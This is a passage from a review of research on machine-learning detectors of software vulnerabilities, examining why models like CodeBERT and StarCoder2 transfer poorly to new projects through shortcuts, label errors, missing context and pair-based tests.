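- 160 pairs with kinds of fix that also occur in the training data
- 178 pairs with kinds of fix that do not occur there, although the type of flaw does
- 148 pairs from left-out projects, including PostgreSQL and krb5, a network login system
- 121 pairs for flaws that became public in 2024

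The researchers grouped similar fixes by comparing short runs of characters in only the lines each patch changed. Two patches that add similar length checks can therefore fall into one group even if the surrounding functions have nothing in common.

The team removed whole projects first, then flaws from 2024, then unfamiliar fixes, so the group of left-out projects may include all three kinds of novelty. For example, a PostgreSQL flaw from 2024 with an unusual fix would count only as a case from a left-out project.

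Their main detector was a CodeBERT model fine-tuned to label functions correctly and to give functions with the same label similar internal vectors. It classified 61.4% of all test functions correctly. Qwen2.5-Coder, a language model with over 50 times as many parameters, reached 62.7% after fine-tuning on the same pairs.

On projects left out of training, CodeBERT's accuracy was 51.7%, barely better than guessing. It flagged just over half of the functions that developers had already patched. Chen and colleagues saw nearly the opposite behaviour in a detector that flagged very little in new projects. Poor transfer can therefore lead to either missed flaws or false alarms, and a team cannot assume which.

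Accuracy on the 2024 flaws was 57.4%. The gap of 5.7 points suggests that testing on a new project lowers accuracy more than testing on newer code, but the groups are so small that the gap could be due to chance. The team also did not repeat the training enough times to measure how much the scores vary between runs.

The test was easier than real scanning in one respect. When a pair was longer than 1,500 characters, the team cut it down to the lines the patch changed and up to eight lines around them. The detector was therefore always given the right part of the function, which nobody could do for an undiscovered flaw. But the cuts may also have removed code that the detector needed. Accuracy was lowest, at 54.2%, for use-after-free flaws, which often depend on code that is far apart, even though the training data had 1,636 examples of them. Accuracy was 72.2% for writes outside the bounds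 of a buffer.

### Pair scores below 25%

The detector got both halves right in 39.5% of pairs in the two familiar groups combined. It did so in 22.5% of pairs for unfamiliar fixes, 19.8% for 2024 flaws, and 18.9% for left-out projects.

A detector that labelled every function by coin toss would get both the flawed and the fixed version right 25% of the time. Ievtushenko and colleagues treat this as the chance level, and conclude from the models' lower scores that they "systematically misclassify" the change that fixes the flaw. That would be a striking result, because a detector can be reliably wrong about the fix only if the fix affects its output.

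But the coin-toss comparison depends on the two answers in a pair being independent. The two functions are nearly identical, so a detector will often give them the same label. A detector that always did so would be right about exactly one function in every pair, giving it an accuracy of 50% and a pair score of zero. In Lu and Lagaisse's test, one version of LineVul flagged almost every function, and its pair score was 0%.

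The published figures are enough to check which explanation is right. Let a be the accuracy, b the share of pairs with both halves right, w the share with both halves wrong, and s the share where both halves get the same label. A pair with the same label twice contains one right answer, so:

2a = 2b + s and b + w + s = 1, which gives w = 1 − 2a + b

For left-out projects, w = 1 − 1.034 + 0.189 = 0.155. Converting the shares into numbers of pairs gives this table:

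| | Left-out projects | Flaws from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Both halves right | 28 (18.9%) | 24 (19.8%) |
| Both halves wrong | 23 (15.5%) | 6 (5.0%) |
| Same label for both halves | 97 (65.5%) | 91 (75.2%) |
| Total pairs | 148 | 121 |

In most pairs, the detector fails to tell the two versions apart. If it were systematically misreading fixes, it would get both versions wrong more often than both right, which does not happen in either group.

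The table also shows that when the detector gave the two halves of a pair different labels, it was right 24 times out of 30 on the 2024 flaws. On left-out projects it was right 28 times out of 51, about what guessing would produce. The pair scores don't show this difference. It is better evidence than the accuracy figures that new projects are the harder case, though it rests on only 81 pairs.

### Measuring how unfamiliar a function is

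A team that runs a detector on a new program has no labels to check its results against, but it can measure how far each function is from the training data. Ievtushenko and colleagues run each function through CodeBERT and take the vector from the third of its 12 layers. They then rescale the vectors to vary equally in every direction, because otherwise a few common features of code would dominate the comparison. The distance is 1 minus the highest cosine similarity between the function and any training function.

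The score is moderately good at spotting unfamiliar code. It ranks a function from an unfamiliar group as more distant than one from a familiar group 74% of the time, on average over the three unfamiliar groups. This figure may be slightly high, because the team chose the layer and other settings that gave the best result on these groups. The original CodeBERT worked about as well as the fine-tuned versions, so others could compute the score without training anything.

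Distance also partly predicts errors. The team sorted the test functions into ten equal bins by their distance within the fine-tuned detector. Accuracy was 83.4% in the nearest bin and 47.9% in the farthest. This gap of over 35 points is between the most and least familiar functions, so it doesn't measure how much accuracy drops on a new project.

The detector could use the score to abstain on distant functions, leaving them to a person or another tool. Accuracy was 71.6% on the nearest 30% of functions and 53.4% on the farthest 40%. If the detector abstained only on the farthest 40%, it would still classify the middle 30%, and its accuracy on the functions it classified would be (61.4 − 0.4 × 53.4) / 0.6, or about 66.7%. To reach 71.6%, it would have to abstain on 70% of all functions.

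Even then, the detector would flag about a third of the patched functions it classified. Patched functions are unusually hard to classify, so the false-alarm rate might be lower on ordinary safe code, but these data contain no such code. Abstention is also least useful to someone scanning a new program. Functions from left-out projects had an average distance of about 0.65, compared with 0.49 for the familiar groups, so the detector would give no verdict on much of that program's code.

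Distance also doesn't reliably predict how much a particular change will lower accuracy. The 2024 flaws were the most distant group, at 0.71, yet accuracy was higher on them than on left-out projects. This fits the theory of Ben-David and colleagues, in which the distance between two sets of inputs is only one part of the possible loss.

CodeBERT's distance score may still be useful because the models' own confidence is a poor indicator of when they will be wrong. Qwen2.5-Coder's accuracy fell from 68.0% in the nearest bin to 53.9% in the farthest, while its average confidence fell only from about 81% to 78%. The distance score predicted Qwen's individual errors only weakly. When a function that Qwen got wrong was compared with one it got right, the one it got wrong was more distant 55.6% of the time.

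To find the source of the false alarms, Ievtushenko and colleagues also ranked patched functions by how much closer their vectors were to those of vulnerable training functions than to those of patched ones. The detector flagged 9.4% of the bottom tenth and 58.8% of the top tenth. In left-out projects, patched functions were on average slightly nearer to the centre of the vulnerable examples than to the centre of the patched ones, which was not true of any other group. The detector was trained to place vulnerable functions near each other and classifies functions from these same vectors, so the finding is partly another description of the error and does not identify what in the code put the vectors there.

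### What a left-out project can and cannot reveal

A cross-project test estimates how well a detector will do on projects like the ones left out of training, if the test has a realistic base rate and reasonably accurate labels. It does not explain why a detector scores poorly.

CodeT5 Small found 42.2% of the vulnerable functions in a random split but only 7.2% in left-out projects. It may have learned project-specific names that no longer appeared, or the flaws in the new projects may have depended more on code outside the function. Wrong labels could also have contributed. If one project's developers often tidy up certain files while fixing flaws, a detector can learn to flag those files and score well on other functions from the same project. Chen and colleagues judged that 60% of the vulnerable labels they sampled from their own dataset were correct, and 36% of those from three earlier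 datasets. All of these explanations would produce the same drop in recall, and Chen and colleagues call the cause unclear. They suggest that models may overfit to the coding idioms of particular projects. Steenhoek and colleagues similarly suggest style, language features and naming conventions.

The left-out projects may also be harder. When a detector scores 49% on one set of functions and 9% on another, some of the gap could remain even if it had trained on both projects. Repeating the test with newly drawn projects, as Steenhoek and colleagues did, makes this less likely to distort the average. A more direct check is to train a second detector with some of the left-out project's functions included, then test both on the rest of that project. The difference between their scores is the benefit of having trained on the project.

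Ievtushenko and colleagues used only pairs, so the base rate was 50% in every group and cannot explain the low accuracy on left-out projects. Lu and Lagaisse's comparisons between datasets are harder to interpret, as they acknowledge, because the datasets differ at once in size, projects, labelling and share of vulnerable functions.

A detector may do better on a project it was trained on because it has learned the project's names, its rules for managing memory or its typical mistakes, or because the training data contains near-copies of the test functions. To test whether names matter, for example, a researcher has to rename the variables in a function, leave everything else alone and check whether the detector's prediction changes.

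## Experiments that alter code and labels to see what detectors learned

To find out why a detector scores poorly, researchers change a function in a known way and compare the detector's predictions before and after. The prediction should stay the same after a change that is irrelevant to security, such as renaming a variable, but it should change after they repair the flaw. Researchers can also remove information that a real analysis would need, such as the order of the statements, and measure how accurate the detector remains.

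Most of these experiments look for shortcuts, which are features that go with the label in the training data but do not make code vulnerable. Consider this function:

```c
int save_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
    char buf[32];
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    return store(buf, len);
}
```

The function copies `len` bytes into a 32-byte buffer without checking `len`. Suppose a detector flags any function that contains both `memcpy` and the text `size_t len)`, because many vulnerable functions in its training projects happened to contain both. We can edit the original in three separate ways: rename `len` to `n`, swap the two parameters (and adjust the callers to match), or add the line `if (len > sizeof(buf)) return -1;` before the copy.

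| Version | Shortcut detector | Sound analyst |
|---|---|---|
| Original | Vulnerable | Unsafe if any caller can pass more than 32 |
| `len` renamed to `n` | Safe | Same answer as for the original |
| Parameters swapped | Safe | Same answer as for the original |
| Length check added | Vulnerable | This overflow can no longer happen |

If some caller does pass more than 32, the detector's prediction for the original is correct, and an ordinary test counts it as a success. The edits expose this shortcut but would not expose every one. A detector that flagged all functions above a certain length would make the same prediction after the rename and the swap, so an unchanged prediction does not prove that a detector analyses the code.

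### Edits that preserve meaning

In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) tried 11 edits of this kind on six detectors. All six were fine-tuned language models for code, most of them from a public leaderboard that uses the Devign dataset. Some edits renamed the function or its parameters, or changed the parameters' order. Others added comments, white space or code that never runs. The eleventh applied one of the other ten, chosen at random, to each function.

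The detectors' average accuracy on Devign was 65.7%, and the edits lowered it by only 2.5 points. On a second dataset, VulDeePecker, they lowered F1 by 4.3 points. The effect varied widely between edits. Renaming, adding white space and deleting comments each lowered scores by about one point or less. Reordering the parameters lowered them by 2.3 to 10.6 points, depending on the detector, and defining and calling an extra function lowered them by 1.8 to 18.1. Pasting code from the training set into a comment lowered scores by up to 11.5 points. Comments cannot affect what a program does, so this drop is hard to explain unless the detectors relied on a shortcut.

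Names may still be a reason for poor transfer even though renaming had a small effect, because Risse and Böhme renamed only the function itself and its parameters. They kept the names of called functions, types and macros, which are more likely to identify a project. Devign also comes from just two projects, the video library FFmpeg and the machine emulator QEMU, and they did not hold either one out, so their result does not show how much names matter on an unfamiliar project.

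The researchers then applied the edits to the training data too. When training and test functions had the same edit, the detectors recovered about 69% of the lost accuracy on Devign and 66% of the lost F1 on VulDeePecker. When the edits differed, the average loss grew from 2.5 to 3.2 points on Devign and from 4.3 to 5.9 on VulDeePecker. The detectors had learned to handle the particular edit used in training rather than irrelevant changes in general.

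Training on a random mix of nine edits and testing on the tenth recovered part of the loss. But several of the edits are similar, such as those that insert comments, so the tenth was not always new to the detector.

### Whether altered code is just unusual code

One could object that real functions rarely contain an unrelated function inside a comment, so a detector that fails on such code may still work well on real programs.

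Risse and Böhme checked whether their edits made the code look unnatural by measuring how well a simple statistical model could predict each token from the one before it. Of the edits, only renaming the parameters made the code less predictable than the original. This is a weak check because the model uses only neighbouring tokens, so it cannot detect that a whole comment is unrelated to the surrounding code. Code pasted from the training set will also look predictable to a model built from that set.

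In their results, renaming the parameters was the most unusual edit by this measure but had one of the smallest effects on accuracy, so unusualness alone does not explain the losses. It may still explain part of the largest losses, which came from pasted comments and extra functions. Comparing code before and after a security fix avoids this problem because developers wrote both versions.

### Vulnerable functions and their patches

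For each vulnerable function in Devign, Risse and Böhme extracted the patched version from the project's history. The resulting dataset, VulnPatchPairs, has about 26,200 functions. The same six detectors, trained on ordinary Devign data, averaged 43.4% accuracy on the pairs. The best reached 52.7%, and CodeBERT reached 29.4%.

A detector that ignored every fix would score exactly 50%. A detector scores lower only if it reverses more pairs than it gets right, calling the vulnerable version safe and the patched one vulnerable. With an accuracy of 29.4%, CodeBERT must have reversed at least 41% of the pairs (1 − 2 × 0.294). This detector reacted to the fixes in the wrong direction, whereas the CodeBERT detector that Ievtushenko and colleagues tested on left-out projects mostly ignored them.

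Function length may be one reason. Fixes often add a check, so a detector that associates longer functions with flaws would rate the repaired version as more dangerous. The vulnerable and patched functions may also differ in some way unrelated to the fix, because Risse and Böhme took the vulnerable ones from an existing dataset and extracted the patched ones themselves. They did not test either explanation.

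Wrong labels also lower the best score a detector can get. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* checked 50 of the "vulnerable" functions in VulnPatchPairs and judged only 36% of the labels correct. If a function was never vulnerable, a perfect detector classifies both versions as safe, and the labels count one of those answers as wrong. It would therefore score 0.36 + 0.64/2, or 68%. In their own check, Risse and Böhme confirmed 68 of 100 Devign functions as vulnerable, which puts a perfect detector's score at 84% or more. Neither figure explains scores below 50%.

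When Risse and Böhme trained the detectors on pairs instead, accuracy on new pairs rose to 59.8%, but accuracy on the ordinary Devign test was only 55.9%. Detectors can evidently learn something from the fixes, but little of it carried over to other functions from the same two projects.

### Scores from word counts alone

In a later study with Jing Liu, Risse and colleagues trained a simple classifier on how often each word occurs in a function, ignoring the order of the words. Word order ought to matter, because without it the classifier cannot detect whether a length check comes before or after the copy it is supposed to protect. The table compares the classifier's F1 with the best published result and with the F1 from flagging every function, which can be calculated from each dataset's base rate.

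| Dataset | Flag everything | Word counts | Best published detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 9% | 86% | 96% |
| Devign | 65% | 62% | 68% |
| DiverseVul | 10% | 11% | 48% |

The BigVul result is the most damaging. Something in the choice of words reveals the label. This fits the suspicion, from the tests across datasets, that BigVul contains such clues in every project.

On Devign, accuracy is a fairer measure than F1, because flagging every function gets a higher F1 than the word counts do. The word counts reached 63% accuracy, against 52% for calling every function safe. On DiverseVul they were almost useless, so a detector that scores 48% there must be using something else, possibly real analysis, near-copies or a more complicated shortcut. As Risse and colleagues acknowledge, a high score from word counts proves that a shortcut exists in the data but not that a particular detector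 uses it.

### Wrong labels and missing context

In the same study, two security researchers spent more than 150 hours manually checking 300 functions labelled vulnerable, 100 from each of three datasets. They confirmed 39% of the sampled labels from BigVul, 47% from Devign and 65% from DiverseVul.

Estimates of label accuracy vary between audits. For Devign alone, they include 24% from *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* and the 68% from Risse and Böhme. The samples were small, and the reviewers used different standards. The 24% estimate, for example, counts a label as wrong if the flaw is spread over several functions. *The Data Problem in Software Vulnerability Analysis* (Nong, Du and colleagues, 2026), a review based on 1,522 papers, cites label accuracy below 60% in widely used datasets.

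Most of these errors arise because the datasets label every function changed by a presumed security fix as vulnerable. Suppose developers repair `save_name` by adding a third parameter for the size of the destination. Every function that calls `save_name` must now pass this argument, so the commit changes all of them and the dataset labels them all vulnerable. Such accompanying changes caused 48% of the wrong labels that Risse and colleagues found in BigVul and 66% of those in DiverseVul. In Devign, just over half of the wrong labels came from commits that fixed no vulnerability.

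A detector trained on these labels can learn to flag any function that calls `save_name`, but this shortcut is useless in projects without `save_name`.

Risse and colleagues then asked whether the 151 truly vulnerable functions in their sample could be recognised from their own code alone. Recognising each one required knowing something else about the program, usually what a called function does or which arguments the function receives. They also took 90 functions labelled safe and tried to invent a plausible context that would make each one vulnerable, which they managed for 82.

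A study cited by Nong and colleagues gives a much lower figure. In one large benchmark, about one CVE in six has a label that nobody could reliably determine from the code supplied. The two studies used different data, and Risse and colleagues appear to have applied a stricter standard, asking whether the function's code was enough to be certain. Nobody can be certain that `save_name` is exploitable without reading its callers, but an unchecked copy is still more suspicious than a checked one. Missing context limits how accurate a function-level detector can be, but the function's text still provides some evidence.

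### PrimeVul

*Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* tried to fix the labels with a new dataset, PrimeVul. It labels a function vulnerable if a security fix changed only that function, if the official description of the flaw names the function, or if the description names a file in which the fix changed only that function. In hand-checked samples, 86% of the labels from the first rule and 92% of those from the two that use descriptions were correct. PrimeVul also leaves out copies that differ only in spacing. In BigVul, 12.7% of the vulnerable test functions had an exact copy in the training data.

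The dataset has 6,968 vulnerable functions and 228,800 others, from 755 projects. The oldest 80% are for training and the newest 10% for testing. The team fine-tuned StarCoder2, a language model for code with 7 billion parameters, and got these results:

| Trained on | Tested on | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| BigVul | BigVul | 68.3% |
| BigVul | PrimeVul | 3.1% |
| PrimeVul | PrimeVul | 18.1% |

StarCoder2's F1 fell from 68% on BigVul to 3% on PrimeVul, but the datasets differ in several ways. Vulnerable functions are rarer in PrimeVul, making up 2.7% of its test set, compared with between 4.5% and 6% in BigVul. If StarCoder2 had kept the recall and false-positive rate implied by its BigVul scores, this lower base rate alone would have reduced its F1 to about 57%. The rest of the fall reflects newer code, fewer copies and different labels, and the experiment does not separate their effects.

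Training on PrimeVul recovered 15 points. Cleaner labels probably helped, but the PrimeVul training set is also more like the PrimeVul test set because both went through the same selection. The detector was still of little practical use because it missed about 90% of vulnerable functions when its cut-off was set to flag at most 0.5% of safe ones.

PrimeVul splits its data by date rather than by project, so it does not measure transfer to new projects. It does show that detectors can do very badly on later code for reasons other than a change of project.

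The team also tested 564 pairs of vulnerable and patched code. StarCoder2 labelled both versions safe in 88% of pairs and got both right in 2.3%. GPT-4, prompted to reason step by step but not trained on the task, got both right in 12.9% and both wrong in 8.3%. The paper describes this as no better than guessing, but its comparison with independent coin tosses is as misleading here as it was for Ievtushenko and colleagues. When GPT-4 gave the two versions different labels, it was right in 73 of 120 cases, or 61%. Its ability to recognise fixes is therefore weak, but the result is unlikely to be luck.

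PrimeVul has since become a common test. *Learning to Focus* (2025) uses it to evaluate a method that learns which parts of a function to give a language model, based on the lines changed in past fixes. Scores for ordinary fine-tuned detectors barely changed in the following year. UniXcoder, a small language model for code, had an F1 of 21.4% in the original paper. *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics* (Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues, September 2025) reported an average of 20.7% over ten runs, the best of the five fine-tuned models it compared. OpenAI's GPT-4o, without fine-tuning, scored 5.3% on a sample of the test set, and random guessing scored 4.4%. All of these models received only a single function as input.

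### Counting variables instead of reading code

Weissberg and colleagues tested whether such detectors beat a very simple method. They computed 23 code metrics for each function, such as the number of local variables, the number of loops and the nesting depth of control structures. A classifier trained on only these metrics for ten minutes reached an F1 of 20.3% on PrimeVul, nearly the same as UniXcoder. Using only the number of local variables gave more than 90% of that score.

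None of the 23 metrics measures whether a program checks a length before copying. But equal scores do not prove that the detectors use the same information, so the team measured how the metrics and each detector's output changed together between earlier and later versions of the same function. They took these versions from the function's repository to avoid artificial edits. Changes in the metrics accounted for 42% of the variation in UniXcoder's output, 38% for a similar model called PDBERT and 25% for LineVul.

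Weissberg and colleagues call this a causal dependency, but the experiment does not support so strong a claim. A commit that adds three local variables also adds the code that uses them, and the detector may be reacting to that code. They acknowledge that hidden confounders of this kind could inflate the result. For the two models with about 7 billion parameters, the metrics explained almost nothing. Because these models scored no better, the team suspects that they use other simple features, but it has no direct evidence.

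It is also unclear whether a preference for large functions would hurt transfer. Longer functions have more room for mistakes in both browsers and database servers, so a detector that relied on length might be mediocre everywhere and lose little on a new project. A shortcut adds to the loss between projects only if it works better in the training projects than in the target program, as a rule about one project's allocator would. Weissberg and colleagues did not test this because they used PrimeVul's split by date.

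### Fine-tuning with better test data

Better labels and more context might reveal abilities that older tests hid. Zibaeirad and Vieira (2026), in *Calibration Without Comprehension*, built a test set with both. It contains the vulnerable and patched versions of code affected by 417 Linux kernel flaws, checked by two reviewers. If a flaw involves several functions or files, the sample includes them, along with the macros and type definitions needed to understand them.

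They fine-tuned three general language models, with between 4 and 32 billion parameters, on each of five existing datasets. The best of the 15 resulting detectors averaged 50.4%, where guessing would give 50%. The figures for one model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, on flaws from before 2025 suggest what the training did:

| Fine-tuned on | Vulnerable versions flagged | Patched versions passed |
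|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 31.2% | 68.2% |
| MegaVul | 22.0% | 77.7% |
| PrimeVul | 1.0% | 97.8% |
| VDISC | 90.4% | 7.3% |

Each row adds up to nearly 100%, which happens when a model flags the same share of vulnerable and patched code, whether that share is large or small. Fine-tuning changed how often the model flagged code but not its ability to separate the two versions.

Zibaeirad and Vieira also argue that a model's original bias towards one answer outweighs the effect of fine-tuning. The table does not support that for Llama 3.1, which flagged almost everything after training on one dataset and almost nothing after training on another.

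The extra context made little difference. On the older flaws, the fine-tuned models averaged 43.3% on samples with several functions or files and 41.7% on samples with one. (Averages can fall below 50% because a missing answer counts as wrong.) The two groups contain different flaws, so this comparison does not prove that context is useless. The training datasets also consisted largely of isolated functions, so the models had little chance to learn how to use a caller.

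Unfamiliar programs do not fully explain these failures. About 60% of the older flaws also appear in at least one training dataset, and the models did no better on those. One reason is that the training data often attached the flaw's CVE number to a different function. Where the data recorded the type of weakness, the type was wrong in about 30% of the overlapping samples. The study did not let models use tools or work as agents, so it tested a much narrower use of language models than searching a repository.

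### How much of the loss between projects this explains

None of these experiments can show how much each cause contributes to the drop in detector performance on new projects, because none made the same change on both projects used in training and projects left out of it. They are more useful for explaining why detectors score badly on both.

The edits that preserve meaning lowered accuracy by an average of 2.5 points, while Steenhoek and colleagues found that F1 fell by an average of 11 points on left-out projects. The comparison is rough because the measures differ, but the shortcuts that Risse and Böhme tested seem to have too small an effect to explain most of the drop in F1. Shortcuts based on the names of a project's own functions, types and macros could have a larger effect, and the edits left those names unchanged.

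Wrong labels lower scores on both familiar and new projects. They widen the gap between them only when the errors follow a project's habits, as with the callers of `save_name`. Missing context also limits accuracy in every project, and it widens the gap if a detector has learned what callers in the training projects usually check. Both effects are plausible, but none of these studies measured either one.

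A direct test would be to train a detector once, compare its scores on familiar and left-out projects, and then repeat the comparison after replacing project-specific names, correcting the labels or adding the callers. If replacing names reduced the gap between the two scores from 11 points to 6, names would account for about 5 points. The researcher would also have to check that the gap had narrowed because the score on new projects rose. Placeholders can remove useful information as well as shortcuts, so the gap could also disappear because the detector had become equally bad on every project.

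## Training methods meant to improve transfer

A new training method can serve as a rough version of that test. If removing a suspected cause, such as reliance on variable names, helps a detector find more flaws in projects left out of training, it probably did hurt transfer. Successful methods would also save teams from having to fine-tune on each target program.

### Data flow instead of names

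Steenhoek, Gao and Le (2024), in *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection*, built a detector called DeepDFA that ignores the names programmers give to variables. It borrows from data-flow analysis, a standard way of working out where the values in a program can go. One form of this analysis lists, for each statement, the assignments that may still be in force there. Consider this code:

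```c
char *str = NULL;
if (argc > 1)
    str = malloc(10 * argc);
str[0] = 'a';
```

The first assignment reaches the last line whenever `argc` is 1, so the program can write through a null pointer.

Ordinary analysis tools store these lists as rows of bits, with one bit for each assignment in the program, so the same bit means different things in different programs. DeepDFA instead describes each assignment by four properties: the function it calls, the variable's type, any constant and any operator. The second assignment above becomes (`malloc`, `char*`, 10, `*`), which could describe an assignment in any C program. A graph neural network then passes these descriptions from statement to statement in the order of execution, and learns from labelled functions which combinations are associated with flaws.

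DeepDFA has entries for only the 1,000 most common values of each property in its training data. PostgreSQL's `palloc` would have no entry unless the training projects called it often, so the method removes only some of the differences between projects.

The team tested it on BigVul, leaving out randomly chosen projects in each of five rounds:

| Detector | F1, familiar projects | F1, left-out projects | Change |
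|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDFA | 70.5% | 68.6% | −1.9 |
| LineVul | 84.0% | 71.4% | −12.7 |
| UniXcoder | 86.3% | 76.7% | −9.6 |
| DeepDFA + LineVul | 87.9% | 71.9% | −16.0 |
| DeepDFA + UniXcoder | 89.9% | 78.1% | −11.8 |

DeepDFA's performance dropped much less than the other two detectors' on projects left out of training, but both still outperformed it there. LineVul's lead over DeepDFA shrank from 13.5 points on familiar projects to 2.8 on new ones, which suggests that much of its advantage on familiar projects came from text specific to the training projects.

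The combined detectors are a better test of whether data-flow features transfer. Adding DeepDFA to LineVul raised F1 by 3.9 points on familiar projects and by 0.5 on new ones. If LineVul did worse on new projects because it lacked these features, adding them should have helped more there.

It is also doubtful that DeepDFA's score depends on following data through a program. On BigVul's usual test set, a version that used only the variables' types had an F1 of 68.0%, compared with 68.3% for the version that used all four properties. The types-only version cannot tell an assignment of `NULL` from any other assignment to a `char*`, so it could not recognise the flaw in the example above. It can still learn from the number of assignments in a function, and Weissberg and colleagues got most of their score on PrimeVul from a similar count, the number of local variables. DeepDFA also reached an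 F1 of 68.2% with only 755 training functions, 56 of them vulnerable, and training on another 150,000 brought no meaningful improvement. The team presents this as efficiency, but a detector that had learned a simple rule would also gain little from more data.

Steenhoek and colleagues also tested the models on 17 buggy and five patched functions from DbgBench, a set of carefully diagnosed bugs in programs outside BigVul. LineVul and UniXcoder labelled all 22 functions safe. DeepDFA flagged an average of 8.7 of the buggy functions (51%) and two of the patched ones (40%). The researchers conclude that DeepDFA can distinguish buggy from patched code, but with only five patched functions, the difference between these rates is too small to show that.

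Renaming identifiers is a simpler way to remove project-specific text. *Lightweight Vulnerability Detection from Code Metrics and Token Features* (2026) tried this with small classifiers trained on FFmpeg and tested on QEMU. For the classifier that combined metrics and tokens, renaming raised the area under the precision–recall curve, which summarises precision over all cut-offs, from 0.436 to 0.458. The paper suggests that renaming removed misleading project-specific clues. But the gain was slightly larger for a classifier that used only code metrics, which should depend little on names. The classifiers also performed close to chance. The tenth of QEMU's functions ranked most likely to be flawed contained about 10.5% of the flaws before renaming and 11.2% afterwards, while a random tenth would contain about 10%.

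### Injected bugs first, real bugs second

Real bugs are scarce, so many researchers train detectors on bugs that a program has inserted into correct code. He, Beurer-Kellner and Vechev (2022), in *On Distribution Shift in Learning-based Bug Detectors*, asked why these detectors do well on inserted bugs and badly on real software. They studied ordinary Python mistakes, such as using the variable `width` where the programmer meant `height`, rather than security flaws.

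The detector trains in two stages, first on about 147,000 functions with an injected bug and the same number of correct ones, then on 626 real bugs among about 119,000 other functions. The proportion of bugs in the second stage is closer to that in real repositories. The real bugs used for training and testing came from different repositories.

The test data had 336 real variable mistakes and about 61,500 other functions. The published percentages imply these counts:

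| Training | Functions flagged | Real bugs found |
|---|---|---|
| Injected bugs only | about 3,470 | 119 |
| Real bugs only | 0 | 0 |
| Both kinds mixed together | about 1,430 | 81 |
| Injected bugs, then injected bugs at a realistic base rate | 59 | 21 |
| Injected bugs, then real bugs at a realistic base rate | 71 | 46 |

The last two rows show how an unrealistic base rate and artificial bugs, which usually occur together, each hurt the detector. A second training stage with a realistic base rate but injected bugs cut false alarms from about 3,350 to 38. Using real bugs in that stage more than doubled the number of bugs found and lowered false alarms to 25.

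The detector trained with the full method found fewer bugs than the one trained on injected bugs alone, but it was better at ranking functions. When He and colleagues compared precision across all cut-offs, the average was three to four times as high with the full method, which greater caution alone would not explain.

Next, He and colleagues scanned the latest versions of other repositories and checked 100 warnings of each type by hand. Of the warnings about variable mistakes, 50 were bugs, 10 were lesser problems such as unused variables, and 40 were false alarms. Of the warnings about arguments passed in the wrong order, 80 were false alarms. Most of those 80 involved functions specific to one repository, while the bugs found mostly involved Python's standard library or popular packages. They had corrected for artificial bugs and an artificial base rate, but unfamiliar project code still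 caused errors.

### Cleaner labels and generated examples

If wrong labels teach detectors shortcuts, correcting the labels should improve transfer. In *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck*, Li, Bui and colleagues (2025) first audited seven public datasets containing 304,726 pairs of functions from before and after a fix. They removed 22,767 duplicate pairs, nearly all from CVEfixes, which lost 54% of its contents. In another 180,241 pairs, the two versions were identical. These included 94% of BigVul's pairs, but this probably reflects the dataset's format, because about 94% of its functions are safe and had no flaw to fix.

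About 70% of PrimeVul's vulnerable functions also appear in DiverseVul, so testing a model on one dataset after training it on the other is not an independent test. The audit that measured this overlap counted only functions that were identical apart from spacing, so it would have missed copies with renamed variables.

The team used what was left to build two datasets, TitanVul for training and BenchVul for testing. TitanVul has 38,863 vulnerable functions and their fixes. The team filtered the candidates by using language models to check whether each change repaired a security flaw. BenchVul has 50 vulnerable functions and 50 fixed ones for each of 25 dangerous weakness types. Reviewers checked a sample of its pairs and judged 92% correct.

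UniXcoder's accuracy varied greatly with its training data. Guessing would score 50% throughout:

| Trained on | Test set from the same dataset | BenchVul | BenchVul, C and C++ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul | 77.6% | 51.9% | 55.2% |
| DiverseVul | 58.8% | 61.9% | 69.7% |
| PrimeVul | 54.9% | 64% | 70.6% |
| TitanVul | 58.4% | 76.7% | 73.0% |
| TitanVul and generated examples | not given | 87.4% | not given |

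The BigVul result is consistent with other evidence that detectors learn clues peculiar to that dataset. The TitanVul result is harder to interpret, because a detector normally does best on data like its training data, yet this one scored 18 points higher on BenchVul than on its own test set. Li and colleagues credit TitanVul's quality. But detectors trained on DiverseVul and PrimeVul also did better on BenchVul than on their own test sets, so BenchVul is probably an easier test. Its reviewers kept only flaws that a reader can recognise from one function, which removes the cases that most need outside context.

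Data quality still seems to matter, since UniXcoder reached only 64.7% on BenchVul after training on all the public datasets combined, with duplicates removed. But on C and C++ code, TitanVul's lead over PrimeVul shrinks from about 13 points to 2.4, which could be chance with 230 test pairs. Much of the 13-point lead may come from TitanVul's wider range of languages and weakness types. The benefit of training on TitanVul also depended on the model. CodeBERT scored 50.4% because it flagged almost nothing as vulnerable.

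The jump to 87.4% came from adding 100 generated vulnerable examples for each weakness type. The team prompted a language model to invent an application and write flawed code for it, then used further prompts to repair and review the code. They used the same generator to fill gaps in BenchVul. They checked that no example appeared in both sets, but the detector could still learn the generator's style, such as how its flawed code differs from its repairs. The generator also adds comments explaining each fix to the repaired code, and if the team left those in, a detector could use them to tell repaired code from flawed code.

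This problem may be serious for hard-coded passwords, where accuracy rose from 60% to 83%, one of the clearest gains. The seven datasets had only 21 examples of this weakness, so at least 29 of the 50 test pairs came from the generator. The rarest weaknesses generally needed the most generated test code and also gained the most from generated training code. Having more examples of rare flaws could explain that pattern, but so could familiarity with the generator. Testing on only the real pairs would help separate these explanations.

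*Data and Context Matter* makes a stronger claim for clean data. A version of UniXcoder trained on the paper's own dataset, VulGate, had an F1 of 89.1% on functions from PrimeVul. The paper calls this a breakthrough because earlier detectors scored about 21% on PrimeVul. But just over half of the functions in the paper's version of the test were vulnerable, compared with 2.7% in PrimeVul's own test set. If the detector's recall and false-positive rate stayed the same, its F1 at that lower base rate would be about 26%. The team also removed overlapping functions but not overlapping projects, so the detector may have trained on other code from the tested projects.

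### Causal and contrastive training

Causal training tries to remove shortcuts that researchers have identified. *Towards Causal Deep Learning for Vulnerability Detection* (2023) first alters code to find features that mislead a detector. It then applies do-calculus, a set of rules for working out from observed data what would happen if someone changed one factor, to make predictions depend on the code's behaviour regardless of the misleading features. The paper reports better accuracy and generalisation, but the method can only correct for features that researchers have thought to look for.

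Contrastive training gives a model examples to compare and pushes its internal vectors or scores apart when the labels differ. This is not enough by itself to ensure transfer. Ievtushenko and colleagues tested a CodeBERT detector trained this way, and it still performed close to guessing on projects left out of training.

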